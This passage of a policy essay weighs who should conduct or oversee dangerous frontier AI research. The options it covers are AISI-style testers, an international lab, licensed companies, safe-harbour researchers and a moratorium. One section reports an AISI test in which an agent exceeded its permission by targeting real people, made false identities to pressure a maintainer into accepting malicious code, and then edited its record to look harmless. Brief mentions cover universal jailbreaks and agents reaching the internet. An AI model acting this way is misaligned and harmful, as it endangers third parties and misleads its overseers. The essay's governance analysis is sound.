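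How much a developer gains from a private model depends mostly on how long it stays private. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model lets its owner do research 40% faster than rivals with public models. The owner would gain about five weeks of progress by keeping the model private for three months, and almost five months by keeping it private for a year. If the owner never releases the model, its lead can keep growing until a rival matches the model.

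*Model access for third parties* ranks non-release first among the ways outsiders can fall behind, followed by delay and then safeguards. In the case of Mythos Preview, safeguards mattered most. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, about two months after Mythos Preview was announced, but its safeguards blocked frontier AI research, so competitors are still waiting for a model they can use for that purpose. The rule would therefore have to require release on the same terms the developer has. Otherwise, a developer could release a version with these safeguards and keep using one without them.

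Its worst fault is that it would reward early release. In April 2026, Anthropic would have had to choose between keeping Mythos Preview out of its own research and giving it to everybody while thousands of serious software flaws were unpatched. A company racing its competitors would be tempted to release. Opening the model only to competitors and testers would avoid some of this danger, but it would give a dangerous tool to developers who may be less careful, and to anyone who can steal it from them.

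Whether sharing would make the race safer is also uncertain. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader that knows everyone's skill is only as careful as its lead allows, and sharing would shrink the lead. But teams in that model also take more care if they don't mind losing, and a company would mind coming second less if it were going to get the winner's AI anyway. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the leaders mainly want the technology or mainly want to be first.

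A practical version would have to exempt safety tests, since developers should test a model before releasing it. They could then call much of their ordinary research a test. The line is also blurred in training, where one version of a model may write exercises for the next or grade its answers.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next one creates no pressure to release early, but it doesn't help anyone outside the company. A developer could be allowed to use a new model for frontier research only after government testers, independent researchers and some competitors had been able to use it for the same purpose for a fixed time, perhaps the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. They would use it on the developer's computers, so the weights would stay there and the public would get nothing dangerous. Someone with access to the developer's internal records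 would have to check that it had waited, because outsiders can't tell which model wrote a piece of training code.

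## Who else could do the research

A waiting rule like that would give government testers and independent researchers a share of the work. Some people would go much further and take the riskiest research away from companies or stop it altogether. People who argue for going first usually compare a careful company only with a careless one, which leaves out these possibilities.

The five premises suggest five questions about any other candidate. Would it reduce careless work? Could it contain accidents? Would its results become rules? Who would it answer to? Who would hold the capability?

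### Government testing bodies

Britain set up AISI in 2023. It sells no models, so it gains nothing from a flattering result. It can run the same test on rival companies' models, and developers trust it enough to let it switch off some of their safeguards. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, AISI's staff used to find universal jailbreaks within minutes and later needed hours, but they could still get round the safeguards of every system they tested.

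AISI's record on accidents is mixed. In July 2026 it tested seven models on hacking challenges in 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an agent targeted real people or organisations without permission. Nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the maintainers and created false identities to press one of them into approving the code. After somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

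AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also wasn't monitoring the test live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until the 28th, when a general security alarm picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Staff then stopped the tests within an hour.

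Three days is much better than OpenAI's weeks, and AISI caught its own agents instead of hearing about them from a victim. But AISI, a public body with no competitors, still made the same mistake as the companies by relying on precautions that had been good enough for weaker models.

The main objection to relying on AISI is that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access, control a developer's internal use of a model, or halt a release.

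*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that on 6 December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that such a law would have limited effect because most frontier development happens in the United States and China. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also fears it could cut Britain off from the newest models. He may be right that Britain has little bargaining power. But then AISI's voluntary access is also fragile, since a company that could do without Britain could also stop lending AISI its models.

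The US government could cut off that access too. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the unpublished American framework for testing models stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

AISI's American counterpart is a small centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre has had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) considers the centre's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing. Clune's start-up launched with more than 40 times that amount.

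CAISSI also has a problem with independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the administration recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some work still comes out through partners, such as a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI published in October (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). A House committee voted in June to write the centre into law, which could protect it somewhat from changes in attitude at the White House (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

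Even a well-funded, independent testing body would not stop most careless work, because other people build the models it tests. Those developers would also keep the capability. A testing body can do measurement well, and its results would inform law more directly than a company's, as long as it publishes them.

### One international laboratory, or several

In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly what Clune calls general AI.) It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it, share the benefits, and ban everyone else from the same work. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks.

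MAGIC would have no rivals, so it would have no competitive reason to skimp on safety. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams skimp on safety only because another team might beat them, so a single team would choose complete safety. MAGIC would also have less need to turn its results into rules quickly, because nobody else would be about to acquire the same capability.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's plan depends on the ban, but they say they don't address whether a ban is politically feasible. Countries that could agree on the ban and enforce it would already have stopped the careless projects, so they could take their time deciding whether they also wanted a laboratory.

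If some developers evaded the ban, they might overtake MAGIC. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) mentions ITER, the fusion project that several rival powers are building together. ITER is nine years behind schedule, and private start-ups are on track to overtake it.

Bucknall and colleagues also list four risks rival states take when they do AI safety research together. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the weaker side catch up, reveal security secrets, or let one side plant a hidden flaw in shared systems. All four risks would be greatest in a joint laboratory for building the strongest AI. Bucknall and colleagues think research on how to verify agreements is much more suitable for cooperation, and governments could start that without deciding who gets to build anything.

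MAGIC's other weakness is that it would concentrate capability more than any company has. It would answer to its member states, but if a faction gained control of it, no other organization would be as capable. Yoshua Bengio proposed an alternative in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023: a network of non-profit laboratories under shared international oversight. If one laboratory lost control of its AI, or a government seized the laboratory, the others could help defend against it. The laboratories could also try different approaches to the same problem.

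However, more laboratories mean more places where an accident could happen. If five laboratories each built a dangerous system independently, each with the 2% risk invented earlier for a careful project, the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.6%. The network therefore works best if the laboratories share decisions as well as results. Requiring three of the five to approve an experiment would guard against the unilateralist's curse. The laboratories might judge more independently than five companies would, since none of them would profit from approving an experiment.

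Neither MAGIC nor the network exists. Bengio founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, in 2025, but a network would need several more and governments willing to oversee them. The House of Commons committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. A convention could set common rules but wouldn't by itself create a laboratory.

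### Private developers under licence

Companies already have the models, staff and computers, so another option is to leave the research with them but require them to get permission. A Lawfare article in January 2024 described how a government could license three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and releasing it. The incidents of 2026 suggest adding a fourth stage, using or testing a model inside the company. For example, a licence for releases alone would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

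Writing for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, an article for the law and security journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) contend that regulators can police even what they can't see, because governments can put limits on development that outsiders can verify and audit.

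*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) shows what such limits might look like. American agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The scale is modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories and the hazard categories for nuclear sites. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. Because the agencies would set the thresholds, a developer could no longer change its own, as Anthropic did in 2026.

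ARI (2026) proposes that large developers keep regulators up to date by filing confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, and by reporting any important change within four business days.

A licence would also address careless work, at least in the country that issues it. It would make "known good actor" a status that a public authority grants and can withdraw, rather than a description companies give themselves. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls a licence "an act of exclusion". Exclusion is the attraction here, but it also lets whoever issues the licences decide which few companies hold the capability.

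People on both sides of American politics worry about that power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that an agency might begin by asking for guardrails against cyber weapons and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. The Center for American Progress, on the left, calls the president's existing control over frontier models unprecedented and dangerous, partly because the White House won't publish its framework. Both can cite the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June as a good example.

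War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, argues reasonably that the risk of companies or politicians capturing an AI agency should be compared with the present arrangement, in which companies' unchecked claims already determine what happens. The aim should be to build an agency that is better protected from capture than that. Published criteria and a right of appeal to a court would help a lot, and neither would have delayed an honest decision about Fable 5 by much.

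Writing the rules would be harder. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software is doing recursive self-improvement, and whether the answer changes if the agent also runs experiments and picks the best results. He finds it more practical to require tests of internal models before they help build their successors, but asks who would set the criteria. Epoch AI's scale of how much AI contributes to research could help define recursive self-improvement, but it wouldn't settle how much AI contribution is too much.

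The unpublished American framework already works somewhat like a licence. The White House finalised it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would create federal oversight of development as well as release. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's plan would make government testing compulsory but wouldn't let the tester block a release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills stalled, while those that matched what companies already did became law.

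Legal duties can also leave companies a lot of discretion over what they report. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, but not about an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about which incidents the law covers may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident.

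### Independent researchers

Outsiders such as Transluce have found a lot without anyone's permission. But probing a commercial model in a similar way may break its terms of use, and the company can close the researcher's account or sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith, provided they follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that companies couldn't choose only friendly researchers.

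University researchers could do the work at little cost, and companies couldn't suppress their findings. The researchers would answer mainly to their colleagues and universities. That is less accountability than a regulator might want, but it would leave them free to embarrass a developer. The capability would stay with those who already have it.

Longpre and colleagues limit the protection to people who follow the disclosure rules, so it wouldn't cover an attacker who posed as a researcher and used a flaw to do harm. The protection doesn't prevent dangerous tests from going wrong, though. AISI had a security team to notice the Tor traffic and shut the test down, but a graduate student with a laptop has no such team. For hacking and biology, access would have to come with a secure place to work.

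Safe harbours also wouldn't help outsiders study the models that matter most for self-improvement, because outsiders usually can't use a model until it goes on sale. Safe harbours would do little to stop careless developers, who could refuse to offer them.

The promises remain voluntary. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from one federal law they feared might apply to their work. In October 2024 the Office recommended against it because it thought most of the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from that law. If so, an exemption wouldn't restore access for researchers whose accounts had been closed, and Congress would have to give researchers a right of access.

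### Nobody, for now

Under a moratorium, governments would forbid the most dangerous research until they agreed it was safe to continue. The ban would be a law backed by inspections, unlike the conditional pause that Anthropic says it would join. The Statement on Superintelligence asked for a ban but didn't explain how it would work. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty that fills in some of the details. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the size at which Anthropic wants compulsory testing. Countries would put all but small clusters of AI chips under monitoring and restrict research into getting better AI performance from less computing power.

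That last provision is there because a limit on computing power becomes less effective over time. If researchers keep finding more efficient methods, a training run below the limit will eventually produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. A treaty that restricts only hardware would have to keep lowering the limit.

The case for a moratorium is that it removes the hazard instead of choosing who manages it. It would also take away everyone's excuse that somebody else will do the research. A moratorium could make accidents less likely even if one project cheated, although opponents often say that a single cheat would make it pointless. With the invented risks used earlier, two careful projects at 2% each and three careless ones at 6% each have about a 20% chance of at least one disaster. If a moratorium stops all of them except one careless project, the risk falls to 6%. Even if working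 in secret doubled that project's risk to 12%, the risk of an accident would still be lower than before.

A government that secretly continued its research during a moratorium, while everyone else stopped, could end up with the only advanced AI in the world. An imperfectly enforced moratorium would therefore reduce the risk of accidents somewhat but add a risk of extreme concentration of power. Whether that is a good trade depends on how quickly inspectors would catch violators. R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports Adam Thierer's view that stopping unlicensed training would take "Orwellian" surveillance and that China might not follow the rules anyway. The surveillance would fall mostly on large data centres, which are few and hard to hide, but it would have to cover more sites if small clusters became enough to train advanced AI.

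Companies can't easily arrange a moratorium among themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that American competition law might treat a joint pause as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Even the risk of a lawsuit could deter companies. Felstead suggests that Congress or the regulators create an exemption for cooperation on safety. Such an exemption would be useful even to companies that only want to test each other's models.

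No government has adopted a moratorium, though the public may be readier for one than politicians are. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now, and the Public Isn't in the Room* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Respondents didn't have to weigh a pause against a Chinese lead or a delayed cancer drug, so support might well fall once a real treaty was proposed. In September, OpenAI and xAI backed Amodei's call to slow frontier development (White, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*), but that would be a much smaller step than a moratorium.

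### One hacking test under each arrangement

Suppose a company has just trained a model that may be far better at hacking than its last one, and somebody has to test it with its refusals switched off. During the test, a monitor raises an alert because an agent seems to have reached the internet, much as happened at OpenAI on 27 June.

| Arrangement | Who runs the test | Who can stop it | Who decides what happens to the model |
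|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing body | The body, if the company lends it the model | The body | The company |
| International laboratory | Its own staff | Its staff or member states | Member states |
| Licensed developer | The company, with an examiner present | The company or the examiner | The company, within the limits of its licence |
| Independent researchers | Anyone with access, usually after release | Each researcher, or the company by cutting off access | The company |
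| Moratorium | Nobody, because the model doesn't exist | Not applicable | Not applicable |

AISI would probably stop the test quickly now that it is adding live monitoring. But the company's staff might be using another copy of the same model to write code that week, and AISI couldn't tell them to stop. AISI could report a worrying result to the company and British ministers, and the company could still release the model the next day.

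Staff at an international laboratory could treat every alert as serious because they wouldn't have to worry about a rival launching first. But if a model did well on the test, it would find unknown flaws in real software, and some member states' spy agencies would want to keep those flaws secret and use them. Others would want to warn the software makers at once, especially if they suspected they were the targets. In Bengio's network, a second laboratory could repeat the test, but it would also learn about the flaws.

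A licensing system would make the most difference when an alert is raised. OpenAI's staff looked at their alert and decided to continue. An examiner with no stake in the schedule could have ordered a halt, if given the authority and technical knowledge to do so. The model's score would then determine its hazard level, and therefore whether the company's own researchers could use it the following week. The government would need its own testers to check the scores, so a licensing system would still need a body like AISI.

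Independent researchers would get the model weeks or months after the developer does, with its safeguards on, and would mostly learn how good the safeguards were. But hundreds of them would be trying things that no official test includes, and they could publish a result that both the company and the government found inconvenient.

Under a moratorium, testers could still try existing models with better tools, which sometimes shows that an old model can do more than anyone thought. They would also need to prepare for undeclared models. The first sign of a secret project might be an attack on a company's servers and, like Hugging Face at first, the victim might not know whose model was responsible.
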